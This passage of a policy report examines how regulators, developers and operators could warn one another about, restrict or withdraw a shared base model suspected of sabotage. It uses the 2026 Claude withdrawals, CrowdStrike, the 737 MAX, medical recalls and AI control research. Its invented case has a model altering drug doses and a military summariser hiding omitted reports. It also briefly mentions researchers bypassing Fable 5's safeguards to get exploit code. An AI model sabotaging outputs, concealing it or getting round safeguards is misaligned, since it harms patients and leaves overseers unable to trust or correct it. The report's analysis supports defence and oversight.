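The FDA publishes many device reports with confidential details removed, and it can issue public safety notices. The fleet and the command could both read these but might not recognise that they were affected, because a report can name the hospital product without naming the base model inside it. NHTSA's recall notices are also public, but they can name a vehicle without naming its base model, so the hospital might not recognise that a recall concerned it.

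The public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and even the versions that legislators and the governor receive may omit what companies call trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reports. The state will publish summaries starting in 2027. Officials may also share reports with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so they could lawfully pass a warning to the Pentagon. The law doesn't require them to, and it doesn't set up a separate way to warn hospitals or taxi companies.

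In the EU, national authorities must immediately tell the Commission about serious incidents reported under Article 73 of the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidance mentions a system for alerting other authorities, but only in a single line that gives no procedure. Authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A general warning about a model's behaviour might avoid breaching confidentiality if it left out the hospital's name, the patient's data and technical details of the weights.

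Under the Omnibus, information that the AI Office collects through its new powers to investigate AI systems may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. Protecting people's health is one of those purposes, so the Office should be able to warn another hospital. A warning to a military command is harder to justify, because the Act does not cover purely military systems. The restriction doesn't apply to information from other sources, and a command can still read a public notice.

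Getting information into a classified system is legally easier than getting it out. Military staff with access to a closed network can also read unclassified warnings, and the Pentagon can circulate a warning internally. The practical difficulty is getting it to the people who run the summariser, not just to a general mailbox like the one that received OpenAI's email in Australia.

The reverse case is worse because, if the command caught its summariser suppressing reports, the details would probably be classified, and officials could face prosecution for giving them to the hospital. The Pentagon's contractor rules allow it to share incident information with outside organisations whose missions may be affected, but do not override classification. Someone with authority would have to declassify the finding or write a version that revealed nothing about the mission. A statement such as "This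 model version has omitted relevant items from summaries and concealed it" might be enough for a hospital to start checking.

Since 2017, a published US government policy called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process has set out how agencies that discover a software flaw decide whether to tell the supplier or keep it secret for intelligence or military use. The process covers flaws that an attacker can exploit, so a model's tendency to sabotage may not qualify unless an outsider could trigger it deliberately. In that case, an intelligence agency might want to keep the trigger for itself.

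### Who can order a withdrawal

No single authority can take one base model out of hospitals, cars and military systems everywhere. The European Commission comes closest, because it can act on the model itself.

| Authority | What it can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A general-purpose model on the EU market | Acts on the developer, which may not control every copy |
| AI Office | AI systems built by the model's own developer, and some large online platforms | Mostly excludes medical devices and vehicles |
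| EU national authorities | Other AI systems and regulated products in their countries | Deal with individual products |
| FDA | Medical devices sold in the US | Can't recall the same model from cars or offices |
| NHTSA | Vehicles and vehicle equipment in the US | Must establish a safety defect |
| Pentagon | Its own use of the model | Can't make a civilian hospital stop |

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". It also lets the Commission ask for measures to reduce risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The wording on recalls contains no such condition. A developer or a court might still expect strong evidence before accepting a recall as "necessary", particularly if hospitals depended on the model.

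Although the Act uses the word "request", it allows fines for developers that don't comply. Before making a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and end the matter. For example, a developer might offer to block drug orders worldwide while it investigated, which would protect patients without removing the model from the cars.

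A recall request might not stop the use of copies in cars or on closed networks, because the developer may be unable to switch them off. The Commission's power covers only the EU market, so an American hospital could keep using the model unless the developer chose to withdraw it in the US too.

Ordering a product off the market can be faster than acting on the model, at least on paper. Latham & Watkins note that after a report under Article 73, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which may include a recall or market withdrawal. If the AI Office supervises the system, a national authority that suspects a breach must ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, according to the European Union's text. The Office must also notify the authority responsible for the national market concerned before it orders a withdrawal or recall.

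A hurried repair could destroy evidence that other operators need. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect the investigation of the cause. The European Commission's guidance gives software updates and changes to log files as examples of such alterations. If the hospital's supplier replaced the model overnight, investigators might be unable to compare the suspect weights with those in the taxis. The supplier could instead switch the assistant off and keep an exact copy of the model, or ask whoever holds the weights to keep one.

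In the United States, the agency in charge and its powers depend on the product. If a medical device has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, the FDA can order its maker to stop distributing it and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The FDA can then order a recall. After investigating and giving a carmaker a chance to respond, NHTSA can order it to notify owners and repair a defect. The Pentagon can remove a model from its own systems and restrict its contractors' use of it, as it did with Claude.

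SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give state officials a comparable power to recall a model. They rely on disclosure and civil penalties. A US regulator with good evidence of a fault in the base model would therefore need the developer's cooperation to withdraw the model everywhere, or would have to rely on other agencies to act within their own industries.

### Proposals for warning other operators

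Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell its supplier privately and give it time to repair the flaw before they publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting this practice to AI. It calls for standard forms for reporting flaws, programmes at developers to receive the reports, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. It also proposes a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect, including other developers whose models may share it.

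The coordination centre would address the fleet's problem directly by turning one report into many warnings. But it would need to know who uses the model, and no public register records that across all three industries. The proposal also focuses on flaws that outside researchers can describe and preferably reproduce, whereas the hospital has one strange event and logs full of patient data. Publishing details could also help attackers. If a certain phrase makes the model alter doses, attackers could copy it from the warning, but a warning without it may be too vague for the car maker to test.

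In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement among developers to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Such information could help a rival developer check whether its own model also alters doses. The hospital might also learn that a planned replacement has the same fault.

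The agreement covers only developers, so it leaves out hospitals, fleet operators and military commands. Sharing is voluntary and mostly confidential, which may encourage candour but prevents outsiders from checking whether members report embarrassing incidents. Developers may also hesitate to give competitors evidence of a serious fault. Competition authorities might investigate if members agreed to stop selling a model, so a narrow exchange of safety findings is easier to defend than a joint withdrawal.

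A third proposal would include operators. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Many industries, including health care, car making and defense, already have their own information-sharing centers. The new center could send a single warning through these centers, which operators already know, and could remove the hospital's name first.

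Its focus on security threats could exclude the altered dose, at least until investigators suspected an attacker. The hospital's lawyers might also advise against sharing an unproven suspicion that could later appear in a lawsuit. But if a center accepted every odd output, its members would stop reading its alerts. Aviation has a reporting system that partly addresses these problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other safety problems for the US aviation regulator, and the regulator gives people who submit them some protection from penalties. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and issue alerts about the important problems. An AI version would need analysts who could tell a sign of sabotage from a formatting error, and access to someone who could test the model.

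The US executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a clearinghouse, a central body that receives reports and distributes them. It would help protect systems that share a base model only if reports could cover the model's own behaviour as well as conventional software flaws, and if warnings reached integrators and operators as well as developers. An executive order can direct federal agencies to take part, which might help warnings reach the Pentagon. Without authority from Congress, it can't impose a general reporting duty on private hospitals or developers, and a later president could revoke it.

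## Two withdrawals of a leading AI model in 2026

The US government twice forced a leading AI model out of use in 2026, both times without relying on a product-safety law. In February, the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its own systems, and it announced in October that it had finished. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for every customer the same evening. Neither withdrawal followed sabotage by a model, but both give some idea of how long it takes to stop a model that many organisations use, and what slows the process.

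### A Friday evening in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

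Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. The order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for everyone.

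Such a check is even harder when requests to a model come from software, as many do. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the restriction could also cover companies' internal tools and automated agents. If a foreign employee of an American firm used one of those tools, the tool might pass the request to Fable 5 without showing who had made it.

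A developer that wanted to withdraw a model only from hospitals would have a similar problem. It could close the health-software company's account, but it might not know which other customers' products hospitals were using. Working from a list of approved customers is easier. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed off for several more days.

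*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, includes the log of one user's script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the next request failed at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The log covers one account and doesn't show how much of that time Anthropic spent deciding what to do and how much the shutdown itself took.

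If the invented hospital's assistant handled 100 drug orders an hour, it would have processed about 460 more in that time. But the hospital can stop using its own product immediately, without waiting for the developer.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products also had to act. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, on June 12. Amazon's Bedrock service, where AWS holds the running copies, suspended it the same day, according to *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's services. AWS had little reason to hesitate, since there was a government order and Amazon's own staff had found the flaw. If a developer only suspected sabotage, a cloud company might take longer to respond to its request to stop a model.

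### Fallbacks and the return to service

Anthropic's older models stayed available as the obvious fallback. The error message in Willison's log included instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, and GitHub also listed Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as alternatives. Copilot users could choose one of these from a menu, but software that called Fable 5 directly got an error unless its makers had set up a fallback in advance.

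Some companies may not have known they were affected. National Law Review advised them to look for the two models in test systems as well as live ones, under alternative names, and in settings that choose a model automatically. A product that always adopted the newest model could have switched to Fable 5 without anyone at the company deciding to use it.

The older models were a reasonable fallback because the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They would be less reassuring after suspected sabotage, since they might have the same fault.

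The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised only to restore access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article on the dispute, reports that customers of those services got the model back soon afterwards but gives no dates.

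At least some Bedrock customers had a short wait. Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 there at 3:50 p.m. Japanese time on July 1 (2:50 a.m. in Washington), using a setting that sends requests to data centres in the United States. A setting that can use data centres worldwide failed on three attempts from the US and, with a different error, from Japan. A third way of reaching the model returned "not found" in all five regions tested, but Classmethod had not tried it before the suspension, so it may never have worked. Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes customers' requests to many models, also restored Fable 5 on July 1, according to Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*.

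Two customers of the same cloud company could therefore have regained the model at different times, depending on their settings. An operator planning for a withdrawal should find out which route its product uses as well as which company supplies it.

The restored service also behaved differently, even though the model was the same. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. In the company's tests, it stopped more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. It also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and those requests then went to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. An operator that had tested its product before June 12 would have needed to test it again.

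Anthropic could fix the problem quickly with a filter because it knew what kind of request to block. The altered dose would be much harder to filter out, because the doctor's request was legitimate and a classifier would have to detect that a plausible number in the answer was wrong.

### Effects on critical services

A brief search found no report that the shutdown disrupted a hospital, bank, energy company or other critical service. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Nadia Kadhim, who warned that the shutdown could have far-reaching consequences for such organisations in Britain and the rest of Europe but named none that had been affected.

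The most specific complaint came from more than 300 cybersecurity leaders, including Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos. They signed an open letter on June 15 arguing that the order took the best tools away from defenders, according to Corsummit (2026). Defenders who used Fable 5 for routine work may have lost little. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Users of Mythos 5 probably lost more, since Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Anthropic wanted the order reversed, so it had an interest in both claims.

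The lack of reported harm is weak evidence that critical services can safely lose a model overnight. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was withdrawn. At companies using Copilot, an administrator had to enable the model, and GitHub was still rolling it out gradually. Few hospitals could have tested and adopted it in that time, and any that had would still have had whatever they used the week before.

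### The Pentagon's 220 days

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. A dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

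| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | 0 |
| March 6 | First memo sets a limit of 180 days, ending September 2 | 7 |
| April 2 | Second memo restarts the 180 days, ending September 29 | 34 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory notifies contractors | 132 |
| September 10 | A senior official estimates that 90% has moved | 195 |
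| September 29 | The second deadline passes | 214 |
| October 5 | The Pentagon states that it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, warned in the March memo that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. But she allowed 180 days for the removal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that disaster was close. The April memo was almost identical but omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

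The March memo also allowed exemptions. A unit could ask to keep Claude for a mission-critical activity that directly supported national security, if it had no viable alternative and submitted a plan to reduce the risk. Only Davies could approve the request. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a "flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). No public count of the exemptions turned up, so it's unclear how often commanders argued that they couldn't manage without Claude.

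Davies told officials to remove Claude first from systems supporting the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. Units could also most easily claim an exemption for those systems. A hospital that suspected its assistant would have the same difficulty, because it would most want to remove the model from the jobs where a gap in service could do the most harm.

Meanwhile, Anthropic challenged the ban in two lawsuits filed on March 9, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech. The government defended the ban as a national security measure. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on broader federal restrictions that stemmed from the dispute. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation 2–1, MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon could therefore continue to exclude Claude from its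 systems and from work on defense contracts. Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### Whether Claude was still in Maven

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the move was complete and that all the work on the Maven targeting system had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. But people who spoke to the BBC said the department was still using Claude in the week before the October 5 announcement, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Several said Claude was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline).

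The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the BBC's report dates the use of Claude in Maven less precisely than the department's use of Claude in general. Maven could have moved off Claude while other intelligence tools still ran it, which would fit Michael's remaining 10%, or some units may have kept an older version of Maven. But Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that removing it quickly would have been difficult, which fits poorly with a move completed months earlier.

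Neither account is easy to check. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as nearly finished. Several of the BBC's sources were anonymous. Michael's 90% figure is also vague because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or work.

After a sabotage attempt, commanders would need better proof that the model was gone than an official's estimate. Server logs showing that no requests had reached it would be much stronger evidence, but someone with access to every affected network would have to collect them. If Anthropic is right that it can't see what its models do on classified systems, it couldn't provide that proof.

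### What took the time

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another was simple, and the magazine said it takes minutes. But the Pentagon had to do much more before it could safely use the replacement.

The Pentagon first needed an approved alternative to Claude, which in March was the only AI model in use on its classified systems, according to CBS News. OpenAI had signed a deal to supply its own model, but any new model had to pass security reviews before running there. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

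Staff also had to disconnect Claude from each tool that used it, and contractors first had to find those tools. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. Turner added that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. The Pentagon relied on contractors to report their findings through an online form.

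The order moved slowly through the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, which was less than a page long, 49 days after the April memo, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its formal notice to contractors another 49 days later, though some had heard earlier. By then, 60% of the 220 days had passed. The laboratory gave contractors until August 1 to report their use of Anthropic's products and until September 1 to remove them.

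People then had to learn how the new model behaved, and those with the most elaborate workarounds for Claude had the most to relearn. Experienced users knew which of Claude's answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, and so trust the new system too much at first.

Some people were also reluctant to switch. A former senior defense official told the BBC of concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The gap was partly due to features missing from GenAI.mil, which the same official complained about. Michael, by contrast, said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude.

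The lawsuits may have been another reason to wait. Breaking Defense noted in July that a judge could order agencies and contractors to undo much of the work. The main ruling in the Pentagon's favour came only four days before the deadline. No direct evidence shows that anyone delayed for this reason, but a contractor facing an expensive change had an incentive to wait and see who won.

### Speed by delivery route

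The two withdrawals differ in speed by a factor of more than 1,000, but the times cover different things. Willison's log records how long it took to stop a model, while the 220 days are how long the Pentagon took to replace one that stayed in use. If the Pentagon had decided that Claude was sabotaging its summaries, it could have told staff to stop using Claude that day and accepted the loss.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
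|---|---|---|
| Main delivery route | Developer's servers and cloud marketplaces | Closed military networks and contractors' products |
| Time in use before the order | 3 days | About 15 months on classified networks |
| Time until use stopped | Under 5 hours for one tested account | 220 days, by the Pentagon's account |
| Fallback | Older Claude models, already available | Models from other developers, which needed security approval |
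| Aim | Immediate compliance | Planned replacement without a gap in operations |

The way customers accessed the AI explains part of the difference. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 on its own servers without asking customers, but on the classified networks it needed the Pentagon and its contractors to act. How deeply the AI was built into customers' systems probably explains more. If Fable 5 had been part of hospital record systems for two years, Anthropic could still have shut it down in an evening, but the hospitals might then have needed months to restore everything they had built on it. The Pentagon's experience is a better guide to that recovery than to the shutdown.

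Neither case shows what happens when an operator suddenly loses a model it depends on. Fable 5's users had barely started using it, and the Pentagon avoided a sudden loss by taking seven months to withdraw. Real sabotage would probably speed up some steps, because fewer people would argue for keeping the model. It could slow others, since reviewers might want to test the replacement for the same fault.

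In the invented case, the hospital's assistant would probably be the easiest of the three products to stop, because it runs through a cloud marketplace. The military command could switch off its summariser quickly if it was willing to go without one, but a replacement might take months. The taxis run the model on their own computers, and neither withdrawal tested stopping a model that runs this way.

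### Devices and open weights

A software update could disable a model inside a car, but it might take days or weeks to reach every car. A taxi fleet is easier to update, because one company controls the cars and they return to a depot. If 90% of the taxis still lacking the update received it each day, a fleet of 1,000 would have about 100 cars without it after one day, 10 after two and one after three.

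Privately owned cars would take longer. In a hypothetical example, if an update reached 95,000 of 100,000 cars in the first week and then half of the remainder each month, 625 would still have the old model three months later. A few devices that are rarely online can keep a withdrawal incomplete long after most have been updated.

The manufacturer also needs a safe update to send. If the model only answers questions, the update can switch it off. If the model helps to steer, the manufacturer has to check that the rest of the driving system works without it, and the update should install only when the car is parked. That check could take longer than sending the update. The fleet's operator can act faster by keeping the taxis in the depot.

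A manufacturer could prepare by requiring each device to get permission from a server every day to run the model. It could then stop the model by refusing permission, even if it had no update ready. But an ordinary network failure would also disable the model, so a car or medical device would need a safe way to continue without it.

Open weights would be the hardest to withdraw, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Cloud companies that offer the model could stop running it, perhaps as quickly as they stopped Fable 5, which might end a large share of its use. Other holders would have to delete their own copies and any models they had derived from them.

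The Pentagon's search for Claude among its contractors is the closest comparison, but the Pentagon knew who its contractors were, could write to them, and could make removal a condition of their contracts. Nobody has that authority over everyone who has downloaded an open model, and some holders might keep a model because it was dangerous. Withdrawing open weights could therefore take longer than the 220 days, and might never be complete. A single large operator is in a better position. If Nvidia's Nemotron proved faulty, Nvidia couldn't delete the Pentagon's copies, but the Pentagon could order its own staff and contractors to stop using them, as it did with Claude.

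## What sudden loss costs, and how to weigh it against the risk of sabotage

The Fable 5 shutdown came three days after the model's release, too early for many organisations to depend on it. Sudden losses of older technologies provide better evidence of the harm. Aviation regulators grounded a new airliner in 2019, a faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024, and ambulance crews found in 2026 that a portable scanner did not work.

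### A security update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres in many countries.

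CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but millions of machines already had it. The security program loads while Windows is starting, so an affected computer often crashed again before it could download the correction. Staff had to start many machines one at a time in a special mode and delete the file by hand. On July 25, CrowdStrike's chief executive said more than 97% of its installations on Windows were running again. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its main rivals. It had trouble restoring its crew-scheduling system and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

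The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), published on the day of the outage, reported that some hospitals had little or no disruption, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Affected hospitals switched to downtime procedures, the manual routines they keep for computer failures. Some hospitals were affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were also down.

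Researchers at the University of California San Diego later estimated how many US hospitals the failure had reached, using software that regularly checked whether hospitals' internet-connected systems were responding. Of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) had a detectable disruption, according to Digital Health Insights. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that more than a fifth of the 1,098 outages involved patient-facing services. Most services were back within six hours, but some took more than two days.

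The method could show that a service had stopped but not why, so the count may have included outages from a separate failure in Microsoft's cloud that began the evening before. It also missed systems that outsiders can't reach, so the true number could be higher or lower. The study counted outages rather than injuries. Digital Health Insights also gives cost estimates of $5 billion to $10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and almost $2 billion for health care, but money is a poor measure of harm to patients.

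CrowdStrike's failure resembles the withdrawal of a base model in its breadth, because one supplier's action affected unrelated industries within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in little more than an hour, but its customers took days to recover. Losing a base model would be less severe, since a hospital without its AI assistant would still have working computers, records and phones. The loss would last longer, however, because CrowdStrike's customers got the same program back, whereas a model withdrawn for sabotage might never return, and its replacement would need testing first.

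### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, another nearly new MAX had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Regulators started to act before they knew this about the second crash.

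| Date in March 2019 | Regulators that acted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia | Two crashes of a new model soon after take-off |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the UK, the EU and others | Precaution, while the cause was unknown |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Satellite data showing similar flight paths; the US also cited evidence from the wreckage |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, was among the last regulators to ground it. On March 11 the FAA told other countries that the plane was still airworthy, and a day later it said it had found no basis for grounding the plane. The first regulators to ground it did so on suspicion, with less information than the FAA had.

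They could do so within days because a plane is easy to identify and stop. Every airliner has a registration number and a certified type, so officials knew which airlines flew the roughly 387 planes in service. Each country also controls its own airspace and could keep foreign planes out without Boeing's consent. A parked plane harms nobody, and most airlines had other types to fly, although they cancelled many flights.

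A base model is much harder to trace, and no single authority can stop it in all three sectors. The analogy works best for the taxi fleet, because parked taxis are safe and passengers have other ways to travel. It works less well for a hospital mid-shift.

After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the FAA told airlines to give pilots new instructions but let the plane keep flying while Boeing repaired the software. The agency estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime, or one every three years on average. That made a few months of flying look like an acceptable risk, but the second crash came about three months after that estimate. Nobody can tell from an average rate when the next failure will happen, and one crash doesn't prove the estimate wrong. The repair also took far longer than expected, and the FAA did not let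 the MAX fly again until November 2020, 20 months after grounding it.

### Medical devices that stop, and recalls that don't finish

The Philips Lumify is an ultrasound probe that plugs into a phone or tablet. In October 2026 the FDA issued an early alert about a fault in the probe's app. The app could fail to recognise a registered probe and block scanning until the user registered it again over Wi-Fi or a mobile connection. Ambulance and aircraft crews sometimes had neither, so patients waited longer for care. Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths by September 29, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026), which relays the FDA's notice.

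It's unclear from those reports whether the registration fault caused the four deaths. The same alert covers an unstable cable connection that could interrupt a scan, and it doesn't separate the injuries and deaths by problem. Patients who need an ultrasound scan in an ambulance are also often gravely ill already. The FDA still put the recall in Class I, its category for products that could cause serious harm or death, according to Recall Atlas' *Philips Lumify Diagnostic Ultrasound System recall (Oct 2026)* (2026), an automatic copy of FDA data.

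Crews had little reason to plan for this failure. Philips' *Lumify support* page says that users don't need to re-register or be online before using the system. Another company's software had also disrupted the Lumify once before, when Philips (2025) warned customers that some Apple devices running iOS 18 could not show live images. The maker of an AI medical assistant similarly depends on the developer of its base model, and the hospital may not know this until something breaks.

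The Lumify registration fault shows the danger of requiring a product to get authorization from a distant server before it runs, which is one way to stop a model inside a car or medical device. The harm was greatest outside hospitals, where crews had no second scanner. The analogy is imperfect because the Lumify stopped without warning when somebody needed it, while a developer could schedule a shutdown and give hospitals time to get paper forms ready. Philips' remedy was to recommend updated instructions for use. Collecting all the probes would have caused the same loss of scanning everywhere.

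Loss of function is a common reason for recalling AI devices too. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI medical devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the events. Delays or loss of function accounted for 44, which covered about 756,000 units. Each pairing of a device and a recall number counts as one event, so one problem can appear several times.

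Recalls were often slow to finish. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the 182 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. The FDA keeps a recall open until it is satisfied with the correction, and many recalls are repairs, so an unresolved recall doesn't necessarily mean that dangerous devices remain in use. But the delays suggest that completing a recall takes longer than ordering one, even when the maker knows which product is at fault.

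Since most of these devices probably run narrow models, the study is better evidence about recalls than about shared base models. It also leaves out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and an integrator might replace a base model through such an update. Of the 182 events, 79 came within a year of the FDA clearing the device. A replacement model would also be in that early period, so operators should not assume that switching to it is safe.

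### From limiting a model to shutting it down

A developer doesn't have to choose between leaving a model alone and switching it off everywhere. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, published an early proposal for responses between those extremes. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies prepare in advance for break-ins, and sorted a developer's options into five groups:

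- restrict who may use the model, by blocking some customers or allowing only approved ones
- limit how often people can use it
- restrict what it can do, for example by filtering its answers or preventing it from carrying out tasks on its own
- restrict what people use it for, such as high-stakes applications
- shut it down, from taking it off the market to destroying it

A developer can combine these options. In the invented case, it could let the assistant draft medication orders but stop it from entering them in the record, and leave its other functions running. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. They want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on fallbacks beforehand, such as an earlier model, human operators or software without AI, and to put these plans in their contracts.

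They also discuss who should be able to shut the model down. Automatic triggers suit failures that happen too fast for people to respond, while human judgement is better for events nobody planned for. Many people can also share the authority, as at Toyota, where any worker on a production line can stop it. A hospital could likewise let its pharmacists stop the assistant. A developer should be more cautious about letting every customer stop the whole model, since one false alarm would then stop it for everyone.

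Part of the proposal fits misuse better than sabotage. In one of its scenarios, outsiders use a model for espionage and political interference, and the developer limits access for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. This is sensible when the danger comes from bad users, but if the model itself is the danger, these customers keep full access to a suspect model where sabotage could do the most harm. They need an exception from sudden shutdown, but they also need the strictest checks. An earlier model is also a doubtful fallback after suspected sabotage.

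O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models whose developers control access, and described the restrictions as largely unenforceable for open-weight models. The car and the closed military network present the same problem. *Deployment Corrections* also predicted that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products depended on them. Its examples of quick withdrawals were Microsoft's Tay chatbot, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, withdrawn after three days. Like Fable 5, neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it.

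The idea has since been put into practice, though unevenly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same group, describes a spectrum of options that need continuous logging and agreed thresholds for action. The European Commission can now request restrictions as well as recalls. When Anthropic brought back Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it used two of the listed options by limiting access to approved users and adding a new filter.

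Research on "AI control" has produced ways to restrict a model that may be working against its operator. In late 2023, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research tested ways of getting useful code from a strong model they treated as a possible saboteur. A weaker, trusted model reviewed the code, and people examined a small number of the most suspicious pieces. A hospital could do something similar with medication orders, if the weaker model can recognise a wrong dose. None of this research gives operators a threshold for when to stop using a model altogether.

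### Comparing the two kinds of harm

An operator can set that threshold by comparing the harm it expects from keeping the model with the harm it expects from losing it. Stopping now is better than carrying on unchanged if:

p × a × h × T > S + L × T

The left side is the expected sabotage harm while the operator waits for a replacement. p is the chance that the operator's product has the fault, a is the expected number of harmful acts per day if it does, h is the harm from each act, and T is the number of days until a safe replacement is ready. On the right side, S is the one-off harm of stopping suddenly, and L is the extra harm per day without the system. L depends mostly on how good the fallback is.

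Restricting the model is a third option. If a restriction prevents a share e of the sabotage harm but causes harm R per day, because it slows people down, its expected harm is:

(1 − e) × p × a × h × T + R × T

The table applies these formulas to the hospital, the fleet of 1,000 taxis and the military command's summariser. All the numbers are invented. One unit of harm is a serious injury, or something the operator considers equally bad.

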